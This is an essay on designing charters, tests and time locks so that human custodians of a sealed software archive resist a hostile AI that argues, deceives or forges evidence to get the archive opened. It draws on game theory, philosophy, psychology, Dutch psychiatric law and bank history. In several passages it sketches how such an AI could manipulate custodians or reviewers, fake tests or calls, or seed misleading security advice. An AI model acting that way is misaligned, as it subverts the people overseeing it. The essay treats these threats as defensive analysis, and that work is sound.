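Refusing to act on arguments doesn't require refusing to act on evidence. Imagine that the charter lets custodians carry their own stored instruments to the site and test the machines that would receive the archive's software. Suppose that honest requesters could pass this test 60% of the time, because some of their machines really are infected, and hostile ones could fake a pass 2% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.6, which takes them from 0.25 to about 0.008, and the custodian should open. He should do so even if a suspiciously brilliant argument had already raised the odds to 0.40, because a pass would bring them down to 0.013. (This assumes that parties who argue brilliantly are no better than other hostile parties at faking the test.)

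The 2% is also an estimate and could be wrong, but the test leaves much more room for error. Starting from odds of 0.25, opening after a pass remains right unless hostile parties can fake one more than 24% of the time, which is twelve times the estimate. With the excellent argument, opening stops being right if the custodian's estimate of 10% is too low by a factor of more than 3.6. Founders can also investigate, years in advance and with nobody arguing at them, how hard a physical test is to fake, but they can't do that for an argument nobody has made yet.

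The answer can also change if a wrongful refusal does more harm. If people outside are dying for lack of clean software, that harm might be 50 instead of 10. Opening is then right at any odds below 0.5, so the custodian should open in every row of the table, even when the excellent argument has made him more suspicious. The answer changes at a harm of 25 when the odds are 0.25 and about 40 when they are 0.40.

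An adversary will know this and may find it easier to exaggerate the suffering outside than to prove its honesty. It could also argue that a release would do hardly any harm. If the custodian came to believe that the harm from a wrongful release was 20 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 0.5 even if his view of the requester hadn't changed. A rule about evidence therefore has to cover the harm from each mistake as well as the requester's identity. Custodians who can walk to the nearest town and see whether the taps work can judge the harm from refusing much better than those who read about it on a screen.

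### Fixing the rules of persuasion beforehand

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study which rules a listener should adopt when a speaker wants a request accepted whether or not it should be. The right answer depends on two facts. The speaker knows both and may lie about either, but the listener can check only one. The listener announces in advance what he will check and what he will accept.

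One of their examples adapts easily to an archive. The two facts are how clean the requester's machines are and how badly people need the archive, each scored from 1 to 5, with all 25 combinations equally likely. Opening the archive is right if the scores add up to at least 7. The best rule is to open only if the requester can prove a 5 on one of the scales. This rule is wrong in five of the 25 cases. It lets in two requesters it should refuse, those with a 5 and a 1, and refuses three it should let in, those with scores of 4 and 4, 4 and 3, or 3 and 4.

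No rule can avoid mistakes here, because the listener can check only one of each requester's two scores. For most deserving requesters, there is an undeserving one with the same cleanliness score and another with the same need score. If the listener accepts the deserving requester after checking cleanliness, the first undeserving one can be accepted by making the same claim, and if he checks need, the second can. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the chances of a mistake across any such trio must add up to at least 1. The example contains five trios that don't overlap, so any rule must produce at least five mistakes.

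Under the rule, a custodian must turn away a requester with two 4s, even though she can truthfully prove one of them. This is uncomfortable, but only three of the seven combinations with 4 as their highest score deserve to get in. So even after checking the 4, the custodian should think that refusal is more likely to be right.

In other cases the listener does better if the speaker can't predict what the listener will check. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a judge who should release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but who has time to question only one of them. If each witness could have given any of three accounts, the best predictable rule gives the wrong verdict in two of the nine combinations. If the suspect's lawyer has to say what both witnesses claim and the judge checks one at random, the expected number of mistakes across the nine combinations falls to 1.5. Custodians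 could easily copy this by demanding a full account of the situation and then tossing a coin to decide which part to investigate.

These examples treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. For the archive, a wrongful release counts as 100 units of harm and a wrongful refusal as 10. With those weights, opening for a proven 5 would do 230 units of harm over the 25 cases (two wrongful releases and three wrongful refusals), while refusing everyone would do 100, because ten requesters deserve to get in. Glazer and Rubinstein's method can also be used to show that no rule with a single check beats refusing everyone under these weights. Founders who want custodians to be able to open the archive at all would do better to add a second check than to look for a better single-check rule.

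#### When does committing to a rule add anything?

A listener might fix a good rule in advance and later want to break it. Glazer and Rubinstein found, to their surprise, that their best rule doesn't have this problem. If the speaker responds suitably to the rule, a listener who thinks about what each message implies has no reason to depart from it, even if nothing binds him to it. They don't regard this property as essential, since a listener might keep to a rule for other reasons, such as his reputation.

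Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, prove a stronger result for evidence games, in which the speaker has some true evidence and can hide any of it but can't fake any. In their example, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean who wants to pay what the professor is worth. There is a 25% chance that the professor has good news showing a value of 90, a 25% chance of bad news showing a value of 30, and a 50% chance of no news, in which case the expected value is 60.

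If the dean sets salaries after hearing the evidence, professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news keep quiet and blend in with those who have no news, so the dean pays everyone who is silent the group's average value, 50. If he instead announced a salary scale first, he could get professors to reveal bad news only by paying them more than the silent ones, although they are worth less. That would make his mistakes larger, so the best scale he could announce gives the same salaries he would have paid anyway.

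Hart and colleagues show that this holds in general under seven conditions, and that it can fail if any one of them is dropped. They apply the result to the right to remain silent and conclude that courts should be free to hold a defendant's silence against him. The same reasoning suggests that a charter should allow custodians to be suspicious of missing evidence. If someone could have brought a machine for testing but sends an eloquent letter instead, the custodians have a reason to refuse.

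Commitment does help in a variant where the speakers want different things. Suppose half the professors have no news and are worth 60, and half have bad news and are worth 30. Those with bad news would like a salary close to 50, because a higher one brings duties they dislike. Without commitment, everyone stays silent and gets 45. If the dean promises 30 for bad news and 75 for silence, those with bad news reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. He then overpays one group by 15, instead of overpaying one and underpaying the other by 15 each. But once a professor stays silent, the dean knows that the professor is worth 60 and would rather pay 60 than 75, so the scheme works only if he can't go back on his promise.

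#### Which assumptions fit an archive?

An archive easily meets one of the seven conditions set by Hart and colleagues, that the listener's preferences have a single peak. This means that he has one ideal response and likes others less the further they are from it. This is always true when there are only two responses, and custodians often have only two, to open or to refuse.

The assumption that nobody can fake evidence fits this case badly, because a capable AI could forge logs, voices and photographs. The risk of forgery is a reason to bind custodians in advance only if they might fail to allow for it. If a hostile party can fake everything that an honest one can show, a custodian who understands this will give the evidence no weight and will refuse without being bound.

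Speakers also don't all want the same thing. The dean's professors mostly want more money, but an honest engineer wants the archive open only if opening it is safe. She may know that some of her machines are infected, and she might admit it if she wouldn't lose all help by doing so. A charter could promise paper copies of a few drawings to anyone who reports such doubts. Custodians who had just heard that her network was infected might prefer to give her nothing, so a binding promise would make them more generous and could get them honest information they would otherwise never receive.

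Both models also assume that the listener knows how often each kind of speaker can produce each kind of evidence and draws the right conclusion from it, and that speakers turn up whether or not they expect to succeed. An archive is likely to violate both assumptions, because a custodian may misjudge and an adversary may stay away from a custodian it can't persuade. These are the two replies to Good. If founders could find custodians with perfect judgement and didn't care about deterrence, they would have little reason to bind them beyond such promises to honest requesters.

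### Keeping a rule that now looks wrong

Suppose a custodian has accepted all this, and a voice on the radio has just given him an argument he can't fault. He believes he ought to open the archive. What reason could he have to refuse?

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes a woman, Ann, whose friend brings her a complicated investment late in the evening, with an offer that expires at midnight. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she turns it down without claiming that the investment is bad. Raz calls her tiredness an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, whatever their merits. A custodian could likewise say that an argument may well be sound, but that he isn't in a position to act on arguments from an unverified source. He wouldn't have to find a flaw in the argument, which matters because he might be unable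 to find one even if it exists.

An exclusionary reason covers only some considerations. Ann would presumably still leave the house if she smelled smoke. Founders would have to decide what custodians may not act on (unverified claims, say, or anything that reaches them through a computer) and what they still may, such as the result of a test they ran themselves. A persuader could then argue about this boundary instead of the archive, which is a good reason to define it by features that are easy to recognise.

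Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), explains why a rule has to apply even when it gives the wrong result. A restaurant that bans dogs to prevent a nuisance also keeps out dogs that would have slept quietly under the table. If the waiter may admit any dog he thinks will behave, the restaurant is relying on his judgement rather than on a rule. A custodian who keeps the charter only when he agrees with it is likewise relying on his own judgement. Schauer sees rules partly as a way of allocating power, and founders who doubt a custodian's judgement under pressure have a reason to give him less power. They should expect some refusals that everyone later regrets.

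People who bind a later decision in advance need grounds for thinking that the later judgement will be worse. Verbeek contrasts two people who expect to change their minds. Ulysses, whom he recasts as a commuter, wants to go home to dinner but knows that he will prefer the bar once his friends call him over, and he doubts that this preference will reflect what the evening is worth. Mark, aged eleven, finds girls revolting and expects to feel otherwise in a few years. Verbeek thinks Ulysses has reason to settle the matter in advance and Mark doesn't, because Mark has no reason to think his older self will be mistaken. Custodians who hear from a persuasive AI are like Ulysses, but those who understand computing better than the founders did, after thirty years of progress, are more like Mark. A charter that binds this second group against their better knowledge would be hard to defend.

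Verbeek also discusses the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. A patient follows them because the doctor is better placed to judge, but stops if she learns something that would have changed the prescription. That exception is a weak point for an archive, because a persuader will always bring something that sounds new. One answer is that founders can foresee alarming news without foreseeing the details. If they wrote the charter expecting that somebody would one day report a catastrophe and demand immediate action, such a report would not have changed what they wrote, though a verified fact they never considered might have.

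#### The toxin puzzle

These arguments give a custodian a reason to refuse when his judgement may be faulty. They give him much less reason when he is right that the person asking is probably honest, as in the example where his reputation has lowered the odds of dishonesty to 0.05. A well-known thought experiment, Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), has the same structure. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfect brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account hours before it is time to drink. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money.

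The million is harder to win than it looks. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink, and drinking will only make you ill. Because you know this tonight, you can't sincerely intend to drink, even though the intention alone would win you the money. Kavka concludes that people can't choose their intentions at will, any more than they can choose their beliefs. Reasons for acting constrain intentions as evidence constrains beliefs.

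The deterrent custodian has a similar difficulty. He gains from being someone who refuses everyone, but when an apparently honest engineer is in front of him, refusing her does only harm. If he can foresee this, he will struggle to sincerely intend to refuse her. Kavka had earlier written about the same problem in deterrence, where someone has to intend to do something they would have no reason to do if the threat failed. The custodian's case is a little easier because he can't be certain that she is honest. When the odds are 0.25, refusal is the better choice, so the puzzle doesn't arise.

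A custodian who privately means to use his judgement might convince a hostile AI that no argument would move him, but founders shouldn't count on this bluff. Wapner (2024) examines the toxin puzzle with an imperfect detector and reports estimates that real lie detection correctly identifies both truths and lies about 70–80% of the time, so someone who lied about intending to drink would get away with it in 20–30% of cases. An AI that has years of the custodian's letters and conversations may judge his intentions better than a polygraph could.

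In Kavka's story, your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that you commit yourself to drinking by arranging that, if you don't, you lose your fortune to your least favourite political party or a hitman kills you. The billionaire's contract forbids all such arrangements, but an archive's founders are free to bind custodians in advance. A custodian who can't open the vault alone doesn't have to form a difficult intention, or convince anyone that he has one.

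#### Can resolve do the work of a lock?

Some philosophers think a person can stick to a plan without any such device. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends what he calls resolute choice, which means adopting the best overall plan and carrying it out even at points where one would choose differently if starting afresh. The alternative is to predict one's own lapses and either settle for a worse plan or use devices to prevent them. McClennen argues that resolute people do better because they need neither the worse plan nor the devices. For an archive, the benefit could be large, since resolute custodians would not need a vault that stays shut even in a real emergency.

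Richard Holton gives a more psychological account in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He treats a resolution as an intention that someone forms to withstand desires they expect to have later. Temptation tends to change people's judgement as well as their desires, so by the time they give in, they often sincerely think that giving in is best. Holton's remedy is to avoid reopening the question. A person can remind herself why she made the resolution without asking again whether she should have made it.

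Jon Elster defines commitment as requiring the removal of an option, and he doubts that resolve can work without outside help. As Verbeek explains, Elster holds that a person prefers one thing to another exactly when she would choose it if offered both, so nobody can choose against her present preference. If Ulysses prefers to go into the bar when he gets there, he will, so he should take a different road home. On this view, a custodian will open the archive if an AI has led him to prefer opening it, so the founders must make him unable to open it.

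Verbeek replies that this treats preference and choice as the same thing, when a preference is better understood as a judgement about which option is more valuable. Someone can judge the bar more attractive and still go home because he decided to. But Verbeek also rejects the opposite extreme, Scott Shapiro's theory that a genuine decision makes the alternative impossible. If that were right, people could cure weakness of will just by deciding, which they can't.

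Verbeek seems to be right about ordinary life, since people do keep resolutions against their inclinations at the time, but a hostile AI is a harder case. He says a plan resists reconsideration only while nothing new turns up, and Holton's remedy requires not reopening the question. A persuader keeps raising new considerations and inviting the custodian to reopen it. Resolve therefore looks most useful at the start, when a custodian can turn off the radio, and much less useful in the third hour of a discussion. Verbeek recommends outside measures for people who expect to fail to act on their earlier decision, so he and Elster would give founders the same advice about a custodian who can't avoid the conversation or won't end it.

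## Do people stay bound when they later object?

A custodian who expects a long argument could write down his decision before it begins. This is only a soft commitment, but there is some evidence that people who have written down a judgement give it up less easily under pressure.

### Writing a judgement down first

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked 101 students to say which of three lines matched another line in length. The right answer was easy to see. Each student went through two series of 18 judgements. Some sat with three people who were secretly working for the experimenters and who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 judgements in each series. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and watched lights that supposedly showed what three fellow students had chosen. Each student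 therefore had 24 chances to go along with a wrong answer.

Some students recorded their own judgement before they saw anyone else's. They wrote it on a pad they wiped clean after each answer, a sheet nobody would collect, or a sheet they signed and handed in.

| What students did first | Errors out of 24, face to face | Errors out of 24, behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
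| Wrote on the pad and wiped it | not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote on paper, unsigned | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on paper, signed and handed in | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Each figure comes from only 11 to 13 students, but the effect of writing on paper is large. Signing the paper added nothing. Deutsch and Gerard suspect that paper worked better than the pad because students who wrote on paper felt that others could see their answers, even though the experimenters had told them not to sign the sheets and wouldn't collect them.

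Founders could easily copy this by having each custodian write down in ink whether he thinks the trigger condition holds before he hears what his colleagues think. An oath sworn twenty years earlier may not have the same effect, because the students wrote their answers moments before the pressure began.

The experiment also mainly concerned what Deutsch and Gerard call normative influence, the pull of other people's expectations. They distinguish it from informational influence, accepting what others report as evidence about the world. In their example of informational influence, someone judges which of two lines is longer, then learns that a measuring instrument he has always found infallible gives the opposite answer. He might well change his mind, and having written down his first judgment would give him little reason not to. An AI with a long record of being right would be rather like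 that instrument to a custodian.

Loyalty to a group made students much easier to sway. Fifteen more students, also behind partitions, heard that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theatre tickets. They made 12.47 errors on average, more than half of the possible total, and seven mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. Custodians also share a purpose, so this finding may apply to them. None of these fifteen students wrote anything down first, so we don't know whether doing so would have protected them.

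Sticking to their first judgement helped the students because that judgement was nearly always right. Writing down a mistaken judgement would presumably make people stick to it just as firmly, so a custodian who has signed a statement that the archive must stay shut may keep it shut when people really need the contents.

### Savers and smokers who broke their own contracts

Economists have tested commitments that are harder to break than a written note. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 randomly chosen bank clients in the Philippines an account that restricted access to their own savings. The researchers had designed the account for people who wanted to commit themselves in advance, and clients were free to refuse it. Only 202 (28.4%) opened one.

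In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a harsher contract. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Of the smokers offered the contract, 11% signed. Those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer had no effect on the people who turned it down, the contract must have raised the pass rate among those who signed by roughly 27 points.

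That is a large effect for a quitting aid, but 66% of the smokers who signed did not quit, according to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a research centre that promotes such trials. J-PAL adds that nobody knows how much of the benefit came from the money at stake and how much from the deposit collectors who regularly visited some of the smokers. Other smokers were offered cards to help them manage cravings, and over 99% accepted. The cards had no effect on quitting, and a year later fewer than half of these smokers remembered them and knew where they were.

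*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2020) reports an experiment with 913 participants, also in the Philippines, that let savers design their own contracts. Those who accepted chose a schedule of regular deposits and a penalty for missing them. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55% of the people who signed defaulted and lost money. John's preferred explanation is that they set the penalty too low to overcome their lack of self-control. The data fit this, because people who showed more awareness of their bias towards the present were less likely to sign and less likely to default. Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the experiment, also titled *When Commitment Fails*, gives take-up rates of 27% for this contract and 42% for an alternative that only restricted withdrawals.

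An archive can fail through a single breach, so the failure rate among people who bound themselves matters more here than the average improvement, which is useful when the aim is to get a population to save more or smoke less. That failure rate was over half in the two experiments that report one. John's result is also a reason not to let custodians set their own penalties, since the people most confident of keeping a promise may choose the weakest sanctions for breaking it.

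It is hard to say how well these numbers transfer to custodians, because all three experiments tested temptation. Custodians don't crave an open vault the way smokers crave cigarettes, so they may do much better than these participants when nobody is trying to persuade them. But nobody in the experiments tried to persuade the smokers to smoke. Smokers usually know when they have lapsed, whereas a custodian who is persuaded by a good argument may feel none of the shame that would normally hold him to a promise.

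### How Dutch patients arrange to be overruled

Psychiatry offers the closest real example of overriding a person's later objection. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and of mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. During an episode, they may refuse treatment they would have wanted before it and will want again after it. Some therefore write a self-binding directive, a Ulysses contract that tells clinicians to treat them even if they refuse.

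The Netherlands first had a weaker arrangement, the crisis card. A patient could carry this card, signed by relatives and clinicians, which set out their agreements about what to do in a crisis. According to the government's memorandum on the original self-binding bill, published in Officiële bekendmakingen (the Dutch official gazette), the patient could withdraw from the card at any time, and it gave nobody legal grounds to override a refusal. Because the card helped only while the patient still agreed with it, the government proposed a stricter arrangement in the bill.

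Self-binding directives have had a place in Dutch law since 2008, and a new law on compulsory care replaced the old rules in 2020. The rules for writing a directive appear in a consultation text on Internetconsultatie.nl, where the Dutch government invites comments on draft laws. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, describe the regular route by which a court authorises compulsory care. Put together, the process runs roughly as follows:

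1. A patient aged 16 or over writes the directive with the clinician responsible for their care. It describes the circumstances in which they must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm, the kinds of care allowed, the longest time it may last and the circumstances in which it must stop. It also names the relatives to contact and sets a date on which the directive itself expires.
2. An independent doctor or other approved expert states whether the patient can reasonably weigh their own interests in the matter. The patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director then sign, and the public prosecutor gets a copy.
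3. When the clinician thinks the described circumstances have arrived and the patient refuses care, the directive alone doesn't permit treatment. An independent psychiatrist examines the patient, the clinician drafts a care plan, the medical director checks it and the prosecutor petitions a judge.
4. The judge decides whether the patient has a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm, and whether the proposed care is proportionate, likely to work and a last resort.
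5. Care stops when the circumstances that the patient named for ending it arrive, or when the maximum period runs out.

A patient can change or withdraw the directive before it expires, but only by following the same rules as for making it, which include getting the expert's statement. Somebody in the middle of a manic episode would probably not get that statement, and so would stay bound.

A Dutch directive lets other people act over the patient's objection, whereas the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast stopped him from acting. The nearest equivalent in an archive's charter would be a clause in which a custodian agrees beforehand that his colleagues may open the vault without him if certain tests give a specified result, whatever he says at the time. Such a clause would help against an adversary who wants the archive kept shut.

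Dutch law gives less force to an instruction to withhold help. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025), patients can refuse treatment in advance, but clinicians may override that refusal if the patient meets the legal criteria for compulsory care. A charter that keeps an archive closed also withholds help, in this case from people who never signed it.

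#### Delays, and a proposal to shorten them

Few Dutch patients have written a directive. van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most saw real benefits. The policy expert said that for some patients the mere existence of a directive had been enough, because it gave them the peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. (People who have chosen a directive are likely to approve of directives, as van Melle and colleagues acknowledge.)

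The common complaint was that the procedure was too slow. A patient can go from well to very ill within days. One nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment should start at once, but the authorisation still did not arrive within the three days it should have taken. In another case the patient had asked for immediate medication in the directive, but the ward didn't learn of the directive until a week after the patient's admission.

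The law has been amended several times a year since 2020, according to Nauta and Meynen, and critics have called it a "bureaucratic monster". The draft on Internetconsultatie.nl proposes a separate, shorter route to court for directives. Once the prosecutor had filed the petition, the clinician could begin the kinds of care listed in it without waiting for the judge, but would have to give written reasons, and the patient could complain. One psychiatrist told van Melle and colleagues that a directive was useful because it allowed treatment before the patient reached the usual threshold of serious harm, but the draft would require the patient to meet the general criteria for compulsory care as well as those in the directive.

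Members of van Melle's team have suggested another solution, in which the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts apply together to a judge, who hears the patient and rules within 24 hours. That might suit an archive better than acting first and reviewing afterwards. Clinicians can stop a course of medication if the judge says no, but custodians can't take back designs that an adversary has already copied.

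### Why should the earlier decision prevail?

A self-binding directive sets a person's earlier will against their present one, so enforcing it requires a reason to favour the earlier one. For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who might be bound by such directives, using the mailing list of a British charity. Of the 565 people with bipolar disorder who gave usable reasons for their view, 463 (82%) favoured self-binding, 37 were ambivalent and 65 were against it.

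Of those in favour, 89% gave as their main reason that illness distorts their thinking. They mostly described a definite change rather than a gradual one, and several said they became a different person. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. One respondent, who already allowed staff to detain her if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Opponents were more divided. About half worried about practicalities, especially that a directive would go out of date. Two-fifths thought their wishes during an episode were also valid, and the same proportion objected that self-binding would violate their rights or dignity. One person described mania as happy and productive, and feared that a psychiatrist would press her to sign it away. Another wanted doctors to treat current symptoms, not "some guess made the previous year". Founders also have to rely on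 guesses about the future when they write rules for custodians.

The survey is better evidence of why people hold their views on self-binding than of how many hold them, because only 5.61% of the people on the mailing list responded and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?* (2019), found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. That seems sensible, since a person who lets others overrule her needs to know what they are likely to do with that power.

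#### Whose values does the earlier decision express?

Andrew Franklin-Hall argues in *Binding the Self* (2023) that a Ulysses contract has authority over a person's later decision only insofar as the contract better expresses the values she still holds. Suppose a woman cares about her family's security, but during a manic episode she wants to spend their savings on a business idea. If she still cares about her family, her earlier instruction to stop her expresses her values better than her present demand for the money. If she has really come to value adventure over security, the instruction no longer has authority.

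This partly answers critics of self-binding, who have long objected that it can't accommodate people changing their minds for good reasons, and that consent expires. On Franklin-Hall's account, consent does expire when the person no longer holds the values behind it. The person who enjoys her mania could say that her later will expresses her values at least as well as anything she might sign under pressure from a psychiatrist.

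His condition is harder to apply to a custodian. An AI that wants the archive open doesn't need to change what the custodian cares about. The custodian still wants to protect people, as he did when he accepted the charter, but he now believes that thousands will die unless he opens the vault. Keeping to the charter serves his values better only if that belief is false. So nobody can apply the condition without first finding out whether the AI is telling the truth, which the charter was supposed to make unnecessary.

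Psychiatrists can partly avoid this problem because they can often recognise a manic episode from signs such as not sleeping or talking too fast to follow, without judging whether the patient's business idea is any good. A custodian whom an AI has persuaded may sleep well, speak calmly and reason normally from false premises, so an examination would not reveal that anything was wrong with him.

Founders therefore can't write a charter that binds custodians only while their judgement is impaired. Gergel and colleagues mention other designs that scholars have proposed for psychiatry. In one, the trigger is the risk of harm and not the loss of capacity. In another, which they call the most controversial, the directive applies whatever the patient's capacity. An archive would need something like the second, because its charter has to hold against a custodian in perfect mental health. This is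 easier to justify than it would be in psychiatry. Compulsory treatment puts drugs into someone's body and locks them in a ward, whereas a charter only denies a custodian the use of a power that he holds on other people's behalf. (Whether founders may bind custodians who had no part in writing the rules is a separate matter.)

#### Which Ulysses should the crew trust?

Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Psychiatry has a reasonably good answer, because the patient has been ill before. Many respondents in the British survey had been through several severe episodes and knew how each one had changed their thinking. Afterwards they could say which decisions they regretted. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified. If a patient recovers and thanks her doctors,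 they have some reason to trust her earlier instruction next time.

Custodians have no such history, and the first serious attempt to persuade them may be the only one. Founders could give them a little by hiring skilled persuaders, human or AI, to argue for opening a dummy archive, then asking the custodians a few months later what they think of their decisions. Since the opinion changes that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded within five to ten months, some custodians would probably no longer agree with what they had done. That experience would teach a custodian, in a way no briefing could, that he can be persuaded to do something he later rejects. But giving way wrongly in a rehearsal against today's persuaders wouldn't show that he will be wrong when the real request comes.

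Under Dutch law, the validity of an honest change of mind depends on when and how the person made it, not on whether the new view is correct. A patient who no longer wants the directive can withdraw it while well, with an expert present. A charter could similarly let custodians propose changes only at a fixed annual meeting, and never while a request to open the archive is pending. This would protect against a sudden appeal, but would do little against an adversary that spends several years persuading custodians that a clause is out of date.

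### Who judges that the moment has come?

Only 12 of the 565 people in the British survey, who were considering directives in the abstract, worried about whether clinicians could be sure that a person had lost the ability to decide. Some of the Dutch patients, who had real directives, had more trouble with this question. One had written that a bit of excitement was still acceptable, but couldn't easily say where that ended and the first stage of mania began.

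Another patient told van Melle and colleagues about a disagreement over her directive's trigger condition. Her sister, who had seen her become ill before and recognised the signs, phoned the clinic to say it was happening again. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right. The directive was valid and everyone involved wanted to follow it, but it had no effect because the people with the power to act judged that its condition hadn't been met.

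An archive's charter has the same problem. Someone other than the bound custodian has to judge whether the trigger condition is met, and an adversary can persuade or deceive that person too. The sister's phone call was genuine, but a capable AI could fake one, and the staff's reassuring report could just as easily have been false.

The obvious remedy is to require several judgements in a row. Under the Dutch draft, five people must be satisfied: the clinician, the independent psychiatrist, the medical director, the prosecutor and the judge. Suppose an archive had a similar chain for requests to open, and each reviewer, judging independently, recognised a genuine trigger 90% of the time and accepted a false one 30% of the time.

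| Reviewers who must all agree | Genuine triggers accepted | False triggers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

Five reviewers almost eliminate wrongful release, but they turn away two in five genuine requests even when nobody is trying to mislead them. With modest effort, an adversary who wanted the archive kept shut could make each reviewer a little more doubtful. If each then recognised a genuine trigger only 70% of the time, the chain would accept only 17% of genuine requests. In *Choosing to limit choice*, Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012) make a related argument about the Dutch rules, that too many detailed regulations threaten the control self-binding was meant to give patients.

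The table also understates the risk of false triggers, because reviewers in a chain, like the members of a quorum, seldom judge independently. The Dutch prosecutor and judge rely heavily on what the psychiatrist and the medical director write. An archive's reviewers would each have to collect their own evidence and, like Deutsch and Gerard's students, write down their conclusions before seeing anyone else's.

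Who they are also matters. The sister did better than the professionals because she knew the patient well, and a colleague of many years might likewise notice that a custodian has begun to talk about the charter differently. But an old friend is also more likely to believe the custodian's new argument, and an adversary could use either one to reach the other. An outsider who has never met the custodian and tests only the requester's machines has less to be persuaded about, but would miss the change in the custodian's behaviour. A charter could use both, letting the friend call for a pause and making the outsider responsible for the trigger condition.

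Adding another person to supervise these two would only give the AI someone else to persuade. Founders can do more by choosing conditions for opening the archive that require less judgment. Deciding whether "the danger has passed" requires a view about the whole world, which an AI could argue about for months. "Three machines chosen by lot have passed the stored test" leaves much less room for argument, and "ten years have gone by since the founders sealed the vault" leaves hardly any. But a narrower condition is more likely to be met when opening the archive would be dangerous, or to go unmet when people need it.

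## Do time locks hold against coercion, patience and computing power?

A rule that the vault opens ten years after the founders seal it leaves a persuader little to argue about, but custodians who hold the keys can still open it after nine years. American banks had a similar problem in the 1870s, when robbers could force a cashier to open the safe regardless of the bank's rules. The banks responded by installing time locks, which were controlled by a clock inside the door.

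### The cashier who can't comply

By the 1870s, few burglars could open a good safe before its owner arrived in the morning. According to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, a collector's account, robbers began to kidnap the people who knew the combination and threaten them until they opened the safe.

In 1874, according to the New England Historical Society, the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts decided to fit a new lock that needed both a key and a combination. The safe company's installer, William Edson, was working with a gang of bank robbers. He copied the key, then persuaded the bank's officers that only the cashier, Whittelsey, should know the combination. In January 1876 masked men broke into Whittelsey's house, tied up the rest of his household, and choked and beat him until he gave them the combination. They knew the night watchman left at 4 a.m., and just after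 that they took Whittelsey to the bank and emptied the vault of $1.6 million in cash, bonds and other securities.

Edson recommended a change to the rules and never asked anyone to open the vault. The change sounded like good security because a secret that one man knows is less likely to leak. The bank still trusted him after the robbery, when he offered to act as go-between in the ransom negotiations. A hostile AI, or an engineer who relies on one, could give founders advice that sounds just as sensible, years before anyone wants the archive opened.

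A time lock would have made the beating useless. At closing time the banker winds a clock on the inside of the door and sets the number of hours. Until they have passed, the clock blocks the bolts even if someone enters the right combination. Afterwards he still needs the combination to open the door. Amos Holbrook installed the first time locks in banks in 1858, and one foiled a burglary that year, according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. He sold fewer than a dozen. Sargent & Greenleaf had the first commercial success in 1874 with a model that cost about $400, sometimes as much as the safe. Time locks also let banks drop the kind of rule Edson had recommended, because they could tell more employees the combination if none of them could use it at night.

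#### Northfield

On 7 September 1876, eight armed men led by Jesse James attacked the bank in Northfield, Minnesota. The acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, told them that the safe had a time lock and he couldn't open it. The safe was actually unlocked, but according to *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a page by the OCC, an American bank regulator, the robbers believed him and never tried the door. They took $26.70 and left about $15,000 in the vault, but they shot Heywood dead.

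His bluff saved the money because the robbers believed it, and a real lock might not have done as well if they had disbelieved it. The bluff did not save his life. Nobody can know why they shot him, but it is hard to tell a cashier who can't open a safe from one who refuses to. Minnesota's bankers remembered his answer as a refusal and praised his "decisive 'No'" in a Boston newspaper. The robbers also had some reason to doubt him, because it was the middle of the afternoon, when a lock set for the night would normally have released the door.

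A time lock can protect its keeper only if attackers believe he can't open it, and it protects him best if they believe this before they set out. Founders should therefore publish the lock's design, let outsiders inspect it and periodically demonstrate that the custodians can't get in. This matters even if the adversary is an AI, because it could use human accomplices to threaten a custodian's family. It has no reason to do so if it knows that he can't comply. Publicity has a drawback, because attackers also learn when the door will open and can plan around it, as the Northampton gang planned around the watchman's hours.

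### Bankers who feared their own locks

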